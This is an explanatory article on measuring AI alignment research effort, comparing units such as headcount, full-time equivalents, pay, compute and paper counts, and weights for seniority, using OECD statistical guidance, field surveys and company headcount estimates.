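# How to Measure Alignment Research Effort: People, Dollars, Compute, Papers and Quality-Weighted Work

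## What a measure of research effort is for

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. The field splits into agendas, which are lines of research with their own questions and methods. For example, interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, while scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. Research effort means the people's time, money and computing that go into an agenda. Funders, companies and governments want to know how much effort each agenda receives, but they have no agreed unit for measuring it.

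Governments faced the same problem with science as a whole. In June 1963, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, gathered national statisticians in Frascati, Italy, to write common rules for surveys of research and development. A good deal of the seventh edition of those rules, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), also applies to alignment.

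### Two invented agendas

Suppose agenda A has 20 junior researchers, a modest budget for compute (the use of computer chips, measured in chip-hours or operations performed) and many papers. Agenda B has 5 senior researchers, a large compute budget and few papers. Which agenda gets more effort?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a mentored research fellowship that pays each fellow $3,850 a week and adds about $15,000 a month for compute. Twenty people on those terms for a year cost $4.0 million in stipends and $3.6 million in compute. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) gives a salary range of $350,000 to $500,000, so B's five people cost $2.1 million at the midpoint. If B also runs 400 of the newest chips all year, it uses 3.5 million chip-hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median on-demand price of that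 generation at $5.45 per chip-hour in November 2026, which brings B's compute cost to $19.1 million.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 20 | 5 |
| Papers in a year | 16 | 2 |
| Pay | $4.0 million | $2.1 million |
| Compute | $3.6 million | $19.1 million |
| Pay and compute together | $7.6 million | $21.2 million |

A's figure of 16 papers is based on the assumption that 80% of its researchers produce one paper each, since over 80% of Anthropic's earlier fellows produced papers. B's figure of 2 papers is made up.

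A has four times as many people and eight times as many papers as B, but B spends almost three times as much money and uses more than five times as much compute. B's lead in spending comes entirely from chips. A spends more on pay, and B's total spending overtakes A's only once B runs about 115 chips around the clock.

This matters because funders commonly follow a rule of thumb to put the next dollar where the least effort has gone, on the grounds that early work on a problem tends to pick up the easiest gains. Applying this rule to the same facts, a funder who counts researchers will conclude that B is the neglected agenda, while one who counts dollars will conclude that A is.

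### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The rows of the table also differ in kind. Researchers, pay and chips are inputs to research. Papers, reports, blog posts, datasets and tools are its outputs. Outcomes are the changes in knowledge or in the world that people fund research to bring about.

The National Academies' *A Model for Evaluating Research and Development Programs* applies this chain to the US Environmental Protection Agency. In one example, the output is a draft report on the ecological condition of the western states. One intermediate outcome is a framework for monitoring rivers that local and national bodies could use, and another is that states and tribes use it. The ultimate outcome is a protected ecosystem. An alignment version might run from a paper on detecting deception in a model, to a detector that works outside its inventors' tests, to a company that holds back a model because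 the detector flagged it. The ultimate outcome would be an averted disaster, which nobody can count.

Effort is an input to research. In an earlier edition of its manual, the OECD conceded that people care more about the new knowledge research produces than about the activity itself. Its statisticians still measure inputs, largely because results are so hard to measure. As the OECD points out, the effects of research can take a long time to appear, and they often appear in other places and among people who did not do the work.

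Papers are public and easy to count, but a paper count indicates effort only if a given amount of effort yields a steady number of papers. That depends on an agenda's publication norms, meaning what gets written up, where and how often. Anthropic's fellows join with the stated goal of producing a public output such as a paper, so a high paper rate partly reflects the programme's design. B's seniors might spend the year on a system that their employer never describes in public, or on an idea that fails. The National Academies argue that such a negative result can be efficient if it closes an unproductive line of research and saves others the trouble. B's two papers could therefore represent more or less work than A's sixteen.

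### What the input units leave out

Inputs are closer to what "effort" means, but they can also mislead. Headcount is the number of people who do any work on a subject, however little. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time for a year, so two people at half time make one FTE. The OECD wants surveys to collect both, because counting only people whose main job is research would miss professors and consultants who do it on the side, while counting everyone who spends any time on it would overstate the effort. The two measures can differ widely. In one of the manual's examples, a person employed at 40% of full time spends 60% of those hours on research and works for half the year, which adds 1 to a headcount and 0.12 to an FTE total.

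Something similar could easily happen to A. Anthropic takes its fellows in several cohorts a year, so suppose that A's twenty researchers are two cohorts of ten, each present for six months. The headcount over the whole year is still 20, but the headcount on any given date, which the OECD prefers, is 10, and so is the FTE figure, which halves A's lead over B in people.

Dollars are attractive because they put people and chips on one scale. Their main disadvantage, according to the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2002* (2002), is that prices differ between countries and over time, and for compute the effect can be very large. Sarı gives a median of $2.12 per chip-hour in October 2024 for the same group of newest chips. At that price, B's chip-hours would have cost $7.4 million, and B's lead over A in total dollars would have shrunk from almost three to one to about five to four, with no change in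 the research. Some of the price rise since then may come from a changing mix of listings, since each median uses whatever sellers offered that month. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in the rent of a single widely used chip, the H100.

Counting chip-hours avoids the price problem but creates another, because a new chip does more in an hour than an old one. Sarı's median price for the 2020–2023 generation is $1.60 per chip-hour. If A spent its whole allowance on those older chips, it would get 2.25 million chip-hours, nearly two-thirds of B's total, for less than a fifth of B's compute spending. Counting operations would be fairer, but it requires records that outsiders rarely see. There is also little statistical precedent for measuring compute. The OECD insists on measuring both money and people, because each measure helps to cover the other's weaknesses. Its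 manual mentions "standardised computer time" only in a list of things that countries could measure but seldom do.

### Three uses of an effort figure

How much these defects matter depends on why someone wants the number.

One use is to describe how large the field is, what it consists of and whether it is growing. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, measures what share of 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025 deal with safety, with ethics and with race. Papers suit this purpose fairly well, since they are dated and anyone can repeat the count. It helps to use shares because conferences grow. NeurIPS, one of the largest of the ten, accounts for 1,898 of the papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, so a topic could nearly triple its papers there without taking up any more of the programme. The weakness is that the size of the "safety field" depends on how whoever does the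 counting classifies papers, such as whether one on harm to a particular group of people counts as safety or as ethics.

A measure of research effort can also be used to hold a company to a promise. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over four years. Gan also cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The exact wording of such commitments matters a great deal, because 20% of the compute secured by a certain date is a fixed quantity, while 20% of a company's current compute grows as its stock does. In Gan's scenario the stock of compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share for safety amounts to twice as much compute half a year later. Outsiders can in principle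 detect and quantify compute, but according to Gan they will find it harder to tell safety research from capability research, the work that makes models more powerful, and legitimate safety research can advance capability too.

Deciding where the next researcher or dollar should go is the most demanding use of an effort measure. It requires estimating marginal return, the extra progress gained from one more unit of effort given what an agenda already has. Suppose that a funder has $425,000 to spend on the invented pair. The money would buy B another senior researcher, A another junior with a full compute allowance and some money left over, or B another 78,000 chip-hours. Those purchases would raise B's headcount by 20%, A's headcount by 5% and B's compute by about 2%, but these percentages don't measure how much more anyone would discover. If B's five researchers already have more chips than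 they can keep busy, another colleague may add a lot and more chip-hours almost nothing. If they have to wait for chips, the reverse could well be true. B's total of $21.2 million is the same in both cases, so the funder can't use it to tell which purchase would help more.

So a unit can suit one use but not another. The OECD makes this point about government research budgets, which are usually accurate enough to show whether defence research is increasing again but not whether one country spends more than another on environmental research. Similarly, A's paper count is a decent guide to whether A has grown since last year, if its publication norms haven't changed, but a poor guide to whether A is bigger than B. Chip-hours might let an auditor check whether B's employer has kept a pledge, but they would show no effort on a research agenda that consists of mathematicians working at whiteboards.

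### Four tests for a unit

We can compare candidate measures by asking whether anyone can observe the quantity, whether it means the same thing across agendas, whether people can game it, and whether it predicts marginal returns.

Papers are the easiest measure to observe. Staff lists show who works somewhere but not how many hours they work. Advertised salaries are public but understate what a researcher costs. Another Anthropic listing for a safety role gives a salary range of $315,000 to $340,000, with equity and benefits on top. Compute inside a company is the hardest to observe. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use, so an outsider who knew the size of the pool would still not know how much of it went to safety.

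Even full-time equivalents (FTEs), which look like the most neutral unit available, do not necessarily measure the same thing across agendas. The OECD notes that national research needs everyone from the Nobel prize winner to the winner's secretary, so it tells statisticians to sort research staff into categories. If one FTE on agenda A is a newcomer and one on agenda B is a veteran, deciding whether the veteran should count for more, and by how much, requires a separate judgement.

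Gaming becomes a worry once something depends on the figure. The OECD designed its statistics so that countries could monitor their own research and compare it with that of others. Governments then began to set themselves targets, and some countries wrote the OECD manual's definition of research into their tax relief laws. The OECD does not claim that anyone cheated, but people have a reason to relabel their work when tax relief depends on a definition. An AI company could move its reliability engineers into the safety team, and a researcher could split one finding into three papers. The temptation is weak when the figure is only used in a survey of the field and much stronger when a company has made a public promise, so resistance to gaming should matter most when choosing units for pledges.

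The last test is the hardest to pass, because it calls for some account of how effort turns into results. The National Academies cite an example from the US government's budget office. Forecasters cannot easily count the lives that a tornado warning saves, so the office accepts the number of minutes between the warning and the tornado as a stand-in. That works because everybody understands that more minutes give people more time to take shelter. Nobody has an equally firm account of how researcher-years or chip-hours produce safer AI, so anyone who models the question has to assume one. Gan assumes that halving the compute for capability research slows it to about 71% of its former pace. Gan also assumes that learning about safety depends on the share of compute that safety research receives, not the amount, so a company that doubled all its chips and kept the same split would learn about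 safety no faster than before.

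## Counting people: 1,100 safety workers in 2025 and 373 at four companies in 2026

Most estimates of the AI safety field's size count people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025. About 600 did technical work, such as interpretability and tests of what models can do, and about 500 did non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. The figures for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

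The 600 technical workers are a better starting point for counting alignment researchers than the full 1,100, because the non-technical list includes 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator, and 20 at Pause AI, a campaign group. Even the technical list is broader than alignment, since it also covers computer security and work on misuse.

### From team pages to a total

McAleese found organisations using Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up the results. He then visited each organisation's website, looked at its team page, its LinkedIn presence, what it had published and who was involved, and made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). The technical list has about 70 organisations and 629 FTEs, or 604 without the three organisations that closed in 2024. The largest entries are the UK's AI Security Institute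 (50), Anthropic (40), the testing organisation METR (31), Google DeepMind (30) and Apart Research (30), which runs research hackathons.

McAleese calls these numbers FTEs, but a team page lists people, not hours, so he also had to guess how much each person works. The first version of his list included Apart Research twice, with 10 and with 40, and a reader asked whether the larger figure stood for hackathon volunteers. McAleese replied that it was a mistake and merged the two entries. The question was still a good one, because forty volunteers at a weekend event work a total of 80 days, about a third of one person's working year.

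Other readers who knew some of the organisations thought his guesses were too low. One was surprised by the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had at least 40 people, not 30. McAleese explained that he had counted teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and had judged their size partly from the companies' research agendas and publications. He conceded that both companies had grown quickly and that his approach could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, estimated that it had 18 people, compared with McAleese's figure of 10.

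Other errors made the count too high. McAleese had listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, at 25. Someone who works there said that it covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics and that maybe a quarter of it was relevant, which would reduce the figure to about 6. McAleese replied that he had guessed a fraction for each of the broad institutes and might have guessed too high for some.

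Accepting all three corrections barely changes the total. His figures for DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Leverhulme Centre add up to 65, and the readers' figures add up to 64. The close match is partly luck, but independent errors tend to cancel when many guesses are added up. This doesn't make the individual entries more accurate, and anyone comparing agendas depends on those.

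The categories make this worse, because McAleese assigns each organisation to only one. All 40 of Anthropic's people are counted under interpretability, a third of that category's 122 FTEs, although Anthropic also hires for what it calls alignment science. If half of the 40 work on something else, the interpretability count should be a sixth lower, while the total for the field stays the same.

The omissions don't cancel out either, since they all lower the count. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that much safety work happens at places that don't call themselves safety organisations, particularly universities, and that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed that he had estimated the number of people at AI safety organisations and used it as a proxy for the field. He gave the example of a researcher who divides their time between ordinary model evaluation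 and new alignment methods. That person would add perhaps a half to a true FTE count but adds nothing to his.

### How much of the growth is real

Going from 300 to 600 in three years means growth of 26% a year, and going from 100 to 500 means 71%. The curves that McAleese fitted to his 2025 data grow more slowly, at 21% a year for technical FTEs and about 30% for non-technical ones. The rates seem to differ mainly because he counted different things in 2022 and 2025.

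The founding dates in his tables give a rough check. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 243 of the 604 technical FTEs. The other 361 are at older organisations, not far above the 300 he counted in 2022, so new organisations could explain most of the increase. On the non-technical side, new organisations account for 195 of the 489 FTEs, which leaves 294 at older ones, compared with only 100 in his 2022 count. The older organisations may have hired a lot of people, but some of the increase must come from a looser definition. He put the Leverhulme Centre at 4 in 2022, after a reader complained, and at 25 in 2025. He also said in 2022 that he was counting researchers, but 79 of the 489 FTEs are at organisations that the 2025 table labels as advocacy.

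But at least one change lowers the 2025 count relative to 2022. The 2022 technical count had a general entry for about 80 independent researchers, academics outside the listed groups and people in training programmes. The 2025 list includes some of these people under other headings but has no general entry for the rest.

His 2025 model has a separate problem with earlier years because it assumes that every organisation has been its 2025 size since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety staff from 2010 onwards. The model's technical total for 2015 is 56, but a reader who was around at the time would have guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that the figure was too high. The total jumps to 108 in 2016 because five groups founded that year are counted at their 2025 sizes.

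Another reader noticed that the 2022 version had shown fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016. This reader argued that if each new edition adds people the last one missed, the current edition is probably missing people too, and the true number might be 50 to 100% higher. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed the model, because the old one started each organisation at one person and assumed linear growth. Since the model changed too, the revision is weaker evidence of an undercount than the reader suggested.

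Overcounting people in earlier years makes growth look slower than it was. Growing from 56 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 is 27% a year, but starting from 30 people it would be 35%. A third reader compared the post's 21% with a rate of perhaps 30 to 40% for people who work on making AI more capable, and concluded that safety was growing a bit more slowly. With a more realistic starting count, that difference might disappear.

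### Glass.ai's count of four companies

McAleese's figures are most doubtful for the largest AI companies, which don't publish their own. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the companies for staff numbers. They declined, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to work them out from public sources. Olson published the result on 18 March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which Mint also ran. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The column puts the four companies' total staff at more than 11,000, so safety staff make up about 3.4%.

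Glass.ai's software crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for signs of safety-related work, which covered aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure, and preventing them from sending users into psychosis. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, the firm also included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. This makes the description "full time" doubtful, because someone who occasionally reports a flaw may not be an employee, and a fellow may stay for only a few months. The 373 is a headcount, and the FTE figure for the same people would be lower.

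Anthropic, for which Glass.ai found 119 people, told Olson that this figure "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing the risks of advanced AI as their day job. It said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". OpenAI and Google DeepMind also said their figures were too low, and xAI did not reply. According to Mint's text of the column, none of the companies offered a better number.

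Anthropic has an interest in a high figure, but its objection is plausible. An engineer who spends most of the week training a model to refuse dangerous requests may have the same job title as a colleague who makes the model faster, and software that reads public profiles will often fail to tell them apart. Glass.ai's broad search would include some of these safety engineers, but also some people who do little or no safety work. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the count misses more safety workers than it wrongly includes.

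Adding the 373 to the 1,100 would double-count people, because McAleese already includes three of the four companies. He counts 85 technical FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, plus 20 in governance at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and has no entry for xAI. Replacing those 105 with the 373 would give about 1,370, but that figure would mix people with FTEs and use a broader definition of safety for the four companies than for everyone else.

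We also can't compare the two counts to see whether companies are hiring. Anthropic's count rises from 40 to 119 in six months. But McAleese counted dedicated research teams, while Glass.ai also looked for security staff, temporary fellows and people who protect users of the product, so the broader definition could account for the whole increase.

### Where the boundary falls

An older estimate shows how much the definition can matter even when one person makes all the decisions. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, wrote for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He wanted the number of FTEs working directly on preventing an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and he reached it by three routes:

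- From AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, he estimated 196 technical FTEs.
- From an estimate by Gavin Leech, which also allows for a share of academic computer science, he estimated 580.
- From McAleese's 2022 list, with small changes to the categories, he estimated 267.

The method that gives academics partial credit produces almost three times as many people as the database. Hilton took the geometric mean of the three estimates, about 310, and did the same for governance and strategy. He rounded the sum to 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. His estimate thus overlaps with McAleese's 2022 total of 400 and isn't an independent check on it.

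Hilton had earlier put the figure at 300, and he said the rise to 400 reflected a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers. He also thought the difference hardly mattered, because a problem with 400 people working on it is about as neglected as one with 300. That seems right for the field as a whole, but it would not hold for a choice between agendas with 20 people each.

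The three counts draw their boundaries differently:

| | McAleese, 2025 | Hilton, 2023 | Glass.ai, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | about 1,100 | about 400 | 373 |
| Unit | FTEs, by guess | FTEs, by guess | people |
| Coverage | organisations known for safety work | organisations and some of academia | four companies |
| Safety of today's products | in part | only if it also reduces extreme risks | yes |
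| Academics who do some safety work | mostly no | yes, in one of three methods | no |
| Trainees and temporary fellows | some | not while they are still learning | yes, at the four companies |

Whether to count post-training staff is probably the biggest open question. After a model has learned from a huge amount of text, post-training teaches it to follow instructions, be useful and refuse harmful requests. This makes the model both safer and easier to sell. Hilton excludes engineers whose systems might help safety research but are mainly built for something else, which would rule out most post-training staff. Anthropic's remark that safety isn't siloed suggests that the company would count some of them.

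If a tenth of the 11,000 employees at the four companies worked on post-training and a quarter of their time counted as safety, that would add 275 FTEs, nearly half of McAleese's technical total. Both fractions are made up. If all of their time counted, it would add 1,100 FTEs, as many people as he found in the entire field.

Product safety staff raise a similar problem. Someone who works on stopping a chatbot from feeding a user's delusions is doing safety work in the ordinary sense, and Glass.ai counts them. Whether their work adds to alignment research depends on whether the methods would carry over to more capable systems. You can't tell that from a job title, and for some of this work, even the people doing it may not know.

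How academics and students are counted affects the total less but some agendas more. University groups make up about 130 of McAleese's 604 technical FTEs. If their members spend half their time on teaching, coursework or other research, the total drops by 65, or 11%, and an agenda pursued mainly at universities could lose close to half its FTEs. McAleese's count includes 25 trainees, with 20 at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and 5 on a student team at Harvard. Hilton leaves out people who are still building skills, which might rule out some or all of these 25. But trainees at such programmes often write papers, so excluding them all would leave out some research.

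### What a count of people is good for

A count of people is reasonably easy to check for small organisations, which list their staff online, so readers can verify McAleese's entries. What people do inside a large company is much harder to observe. The count also gives newcomers and veterans equal weight.

Nobody has much reason to game McAleese's spreadsheet. But if journalists or regulators started ranking companies by a figure like Glass.ai's, a company could raise its score by putting "safety" in more job titles. Self-reported figures would not solve this, because a company that describes safety as part of everyone's work could justify almost any number.

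A headcount alone is a weak guide to what one more researcher would achieve. When a reader pointed out that the field was small compared with the number of people in green jobs, McAleese replied that comparable projects range from about 400,000 FTEs for the Apollo moon programme to one, Isaac Newton, for the law of gravitation. He thought the Human Genome Project, with around 3,000 researchers, was a closer match, and took it and a few similar projects as evidence that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. The figures came from ChatGPT with web search. Even if they are accurate, they cover only projects that succeeded or are still running, and they don't show how much faster any of them would have gone with another hundred people.

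A count of people is best at showing growth, provided the definition stays fixed. Suppose Glass.ai misses half of the safety staff at the four companies, so that the true number is 746. If it repeats the count a year later with the same rules, misses half again and finds 448, then safety staff have grown by 20%, even though both totals are wrong. Changes in their share of all employees would also have the right direction, even if the share itself was wrong. For McAleese's list, a fixed definition would mean applying one rule for what counts as a safety organisation, recording each organisation's size every year instead of projecting the current size backwards, and correcting earlier years whenever an overlooked group turns up. The growth figure would be wrong if the missed share changed, for example because a company disbanded its safety team and spread the same people across its product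 teams. They would then drop out of a count based on job titles while doing the same work as before.

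## Seniority and talent: how much one researcher counts against another

Counting people, by heads or by full-time equivalents (FTEs), treats all researchers as interchangeable. In the two invented agendas, A's 20 juniors outnumber B's 5 seniors four to one, so B has more research labour only if one senior is worth more than four juniors. Three kinds of evidence bear on how much a senior is worth relative to a junior: how much researchers publish, what employers say a hire is worth to them, and what happens to a leading scientist's colleagues after the scientist's death.

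### From Norwegian publication counts to career weights

In 1926, Alfred Lotka proposed that the number of scientists who publish *n* papers is about 1/*n*² of the number who publish one. For every 100 authors with a single paper, there would be 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. The rule implies that about 60% of authors in a field publish only once. Most later studies found large differences between researchers, though smaller than Lotka's rule predicts.

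Kyvik (1989), in *Productivity differences, fields of learning, and Lotka's law*, found that about 20% of tenured staff at Norwegian universities produced half of the total output, and the more productive half produced almost 85%. He found no essential differences between the natural sciences, medicine, the social sciences and the humanities, even after adjusting for publication type and number of co-authors. That gives some reason to expect a similar spread in alignment research.

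Dividing each group's share of the output by its share of the people turns these figures into weights. The less productive half produced about 15% of the output, so its members published 0.30 times the average. The top fifth published 2.5 times the average, or about eight times as much per person as the bottom half.

In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania used the 0.30 figure in a calculator that estimates how much good one more AI safety researcher would do. The student assumed that new researchers fall in the less productive half and gave them a weight of 0.30 for their first two years. Years three and four get 0.70, which is roughly where the student placed the boundary between the two halves, and later years get 0.80. The student would graduate in May 2029 and, on the forecast used, artificial general intelligence would end the career around 2033. That leaves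 3.6 working years:

2 × 0.30 + 1.6 × 0.70 = 1.72

So 3.6 years of work count as about 1.7 weighted years, out of roughly 15,000 for the whole field. With these weights, a researcher with five years' experience counts as much as 2.7 beginners. Agenda A would still lead B, but by 6.0 to 4.0 instead of 20 to 5.

Kyvik's data only weakly supports these weights. Kyvik ranked tenured academics by output, not by experience. New graduates don't have tenure, so they aren't in the data, and the bottom half may well include professors who stopped publishing decades into their careers. The figures show how much output varies among established academics, but not that juniors resemble the least productive of them.

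The weights also never reach 1, although the average researcher in any field has a weight of 1 by definition. This is cautious for a student estimating the value of one career, but anyone who applied them to every researcher would underestimate the field's total effort.

More fundamentally, papers are a poor measure of what seniors contribute. A's juniors write 0.8 papers each per year and B's seniors 0.4, so weighting by papers would count each junior as two seniors. Most research managers would find that absurd, presumably because they value seniors for contributions that don't appear in a publication list.

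### What employers say a hire is worth

Employers see more of a researcher's work than the papers. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) surveyed 37 leaders in effective altruism, including one each from OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as well as people from animal welfare and poverty charities. It asked how much money they would need to receive to exactly make up for a typical recent hire having to stop working for anyone for three years. The usual answer was several hundred thousand dollars for a junior hire and over a million for a senior one.

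These figures surprised many people, and the following year 80,000 Hours' *why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) warned against relying on them. Most respondents had apparently spent only a couple of minutes on the question. Some may also have been able to raise money whenever they needed it, so an extra donation was worth little to them. Keeping someone also avoids another hiring round, which makes a current employee worth more than an equally good applicant.

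An organisation with little use for more money will quote high figures for both seniors and juniors, so the ratio between them should stay about the same. Management costs, however, can distort the ratio. In an example from 80,000 Hours, every hire takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time per year, so someone who produces $150,000 worth of work adds $50,000, while someone who produces $110,000 worth adds only $10,000. The better hire does 36% more work but is worth five times as much to the organisation. A senior whom an employer values at five juniors might therefore do much less than five times as much research.

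In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put three separate questions to 25 attendees of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run effective altruism organisations. The average answers were:

| What the respondent would gain | Junior | Senior | Senior ÷ junior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their first-choice applicant instead of their second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 | 5.1 |
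| A filled position instead of an empty one | $272,222 | $1,450,000 | 5.3 |
| One more such person in the whole community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 | 3.6 |

The ratio is lowest for the community as a whole, which makes sense because many juniors will later become seniors. Rethink Priorities also compared the median valuations and found that seniors were worth four to five times as much as juniors on each question. That gap is probably wider than the pay gap at many of these organisations. At that rate, B's five seniors count for 20 to 25 juniors, so A and B are roughly equal.

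This near-tie is weak evidence. Respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, several found these questions too hard, and answers to each question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The organisers had also chosen attendees with a focus on effective altruism's brand and funding, so the "senior hire" a respondent had in mind might have been a fundraiser or a manager rather than a scientist.

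The dollar amounts are also a weaker guide to the value of the next hire than they seem. An organisation that gets money for one more junior will often hire someone who would otherwise have been its second choice. The median value of such a person was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thinks may be about what a hire costs.

*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* drew on respondents more closely connected to alignment. A blogger asked readers with experience in the field to value various things in units of one extra technical alignment researcher, of the kind the MATS mentoring programme produces. The median of the 50 usable answers valued one researcher the same as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker. That is a sixteenth of the forum attendees' average figure for what a junior recruit was worth to their community. Part of the gap arises because a few very high answers can pull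 up an average but barely affect a median.

A reader calculated from the same results that respondents valued an AI academic at about five typical technical researchers. That is close to the senior-to-junior ratio in the 2024 survey, but another reader couldn't tell whether "academic" included doctoral students. One commenter thought that people who fit the description of another category, exceptional researchers, could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. If so, a single weight for that category would be of little use to a funder.

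More recent surveys don't settle how much one researcher counts against another. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covered 38 people running AI safety organisations but reported no dollar values. These leaders found great chiefs of staff and people with policy experience among the hardest to hire.

### When a leading scientist dies

None of these surveys can show what an organisation would lose. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) observed such a loss. They started with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, and identified 112 who had died suddenly while still active in research. They followed 5,267 of the dead scientists' co-authors, all on the staff of American medical schools, and matched almost every one with a similar co-author of an elite scientist who had not died. To adjust for quality, they weighted each paper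 by how often the average article in the same journal is cited.

After a star died, the co-authors' weighted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The fall became statistically significant only after three or four years, which makes grief an unlikely explanation. The average star in the sample had 47 co-authors, so their combined loss equalled the full output of two to four of them, while a headcount would have recorded the loss of one person.

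The comparison double-counts some output, because the star would have co-written some of the missing papers. But when Azoulay and colleagues left out all joint papers, the co-authors' output still fell, though by less. They also checked whether the stars had mattered mainly as patrons. Co-authors whose star had ties to federal grant committees lost no more than others, while those who worked on topics close to the star's own lost more. The typical co-author hadn't written a paper with the star for nine years. These results suggest that the stars had been supplying their colleagues with ideas.

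The study covers a small elite, and an average senior probably does less for colleagues, so it would be wrong to credit every senior alignment researcher with the output of another two to four people. The total effect also depends on how many colleagues there are. If one of B's five seniors were such a star, an 8% loss for each of the other four would total only about a third of one researcher's output.

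A star's death may hurt their colleagues but help others in the field. MIT News quotes the researchers' suggestion that when one circle of collaborators shrinks after a death, another might slowly expand to replace it. A funder who cares about one agenda would still count the death as a loss, but a funder of the whole field might not.

### Can anyone pick the best researchers in advance?

You can reasonably weight researchers by past output to describe last year's effort, but to decide whom to fund next, you need to know whether the same people will do well again. *How much does performance differ between people?*, by Daniel and Todd, reviews research on this question from economics, psychology and the study of science. According to Todd's summary in 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), the top 10% of workers account for about a quarter of the output in many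 ordinary jobs, and for anywhere from a third to almost all of it in fields such as science, book publishing and start-ups.

Luck can also produce this pattern. As 80,000 Hours points out, lottery winnings are extremely unequal even though every ticket started with the same chance. Whether research resembles a lottery depends partly on how abilities combine. Suppose a project takes ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 60% of projects, while someone who gets each right 85% of the time finishes 20%. A small and perhaps observable difference in skill then leads to three times the output. If output were instead the sum of the steps done right, the better researcher would produce only 12% more.

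The best evidence that researchers' output is predictable comes from science. High school students' scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict how much they later publish, and one study found that early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck. Daniel and Todd guess that future output is still very unequal in some important fields, though less unequal than past output suggests.

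The review compares bestselling authors, some of whom stay on the *New York Times* list 25 times longer than the median author in the group. One critic objected that these authors may be only slightly more talented, because the winner takes most of the sales, and that citations work in much the same way. The review partly agrees, accepting that citations could be very unequal even if scientific ability is not.

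People who select researchers for a living also report difficulty judging them. After its 2018 hiring round for research analysts, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy reported that, despite a time-consuming application process, in most cases it didn't know who would be a good fit until about two months into an in-person trial. A commenter on the grantmaking survey, who helps run MATS, said that participants' work had repeatedly surprised the staff by being better or worse than expected. In interviews with MATS Research in late 2025, organisations complained that three months is often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

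These accounts describe choices among people who have already passed several filters, where the remaining differences are hard to see. They suggest that weights should be closer to 1 than past output implies, though a proven researcher may still be a better choice than a random graduate. Suppose that luck explains half of each group's distance from the average in Kyvik's data. The top fifth would then have an expected weight of 1.75 and the bottom half 0.65. The ratio between them would drop from about eight to 2.7, well below the four that B needs. Nobody knows whether half is the right share, but anyone who multiplies research years by an ability weight, as the Center for AI Safety does, has to make some assumption of this kind.

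### Why a senior's weight depends on the number of juniors

All the ratios so far treat a researcher's value as a fixed property of that person, which can't be right if seniors also make juniors more productive. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 and found that a major bottleneck for technical safety organisations was the shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even with enough money, a senior can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers. Many organisations therefore hire only people who need little supervision and turn away promising juniors.

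A simple model with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. A senior researcher working alone produces 1 unit of research per year. Each senior can supervise up to five junior researchers, and each junior takes up a tenth of the senior's time. A junior produces 0.3 units per year with supervision and 0.1 without.

- If the seniors have time to spare, one more senior adds 1 unit. One more junior adds 0.3 but costs the mentor 0.1, for a net gain of 0.2. A senior counts for 5 juniors.
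- If at least five juniors have no supervisor, one more senior still produces 1 unit's worth of research and mentoring time, and each of the five juniors taken on gains 0.2 at a cost of 0.1. The total gain is 1.5 units, while one more unsupervised junior adds only 0.1. A senior counts for 15 juniors.

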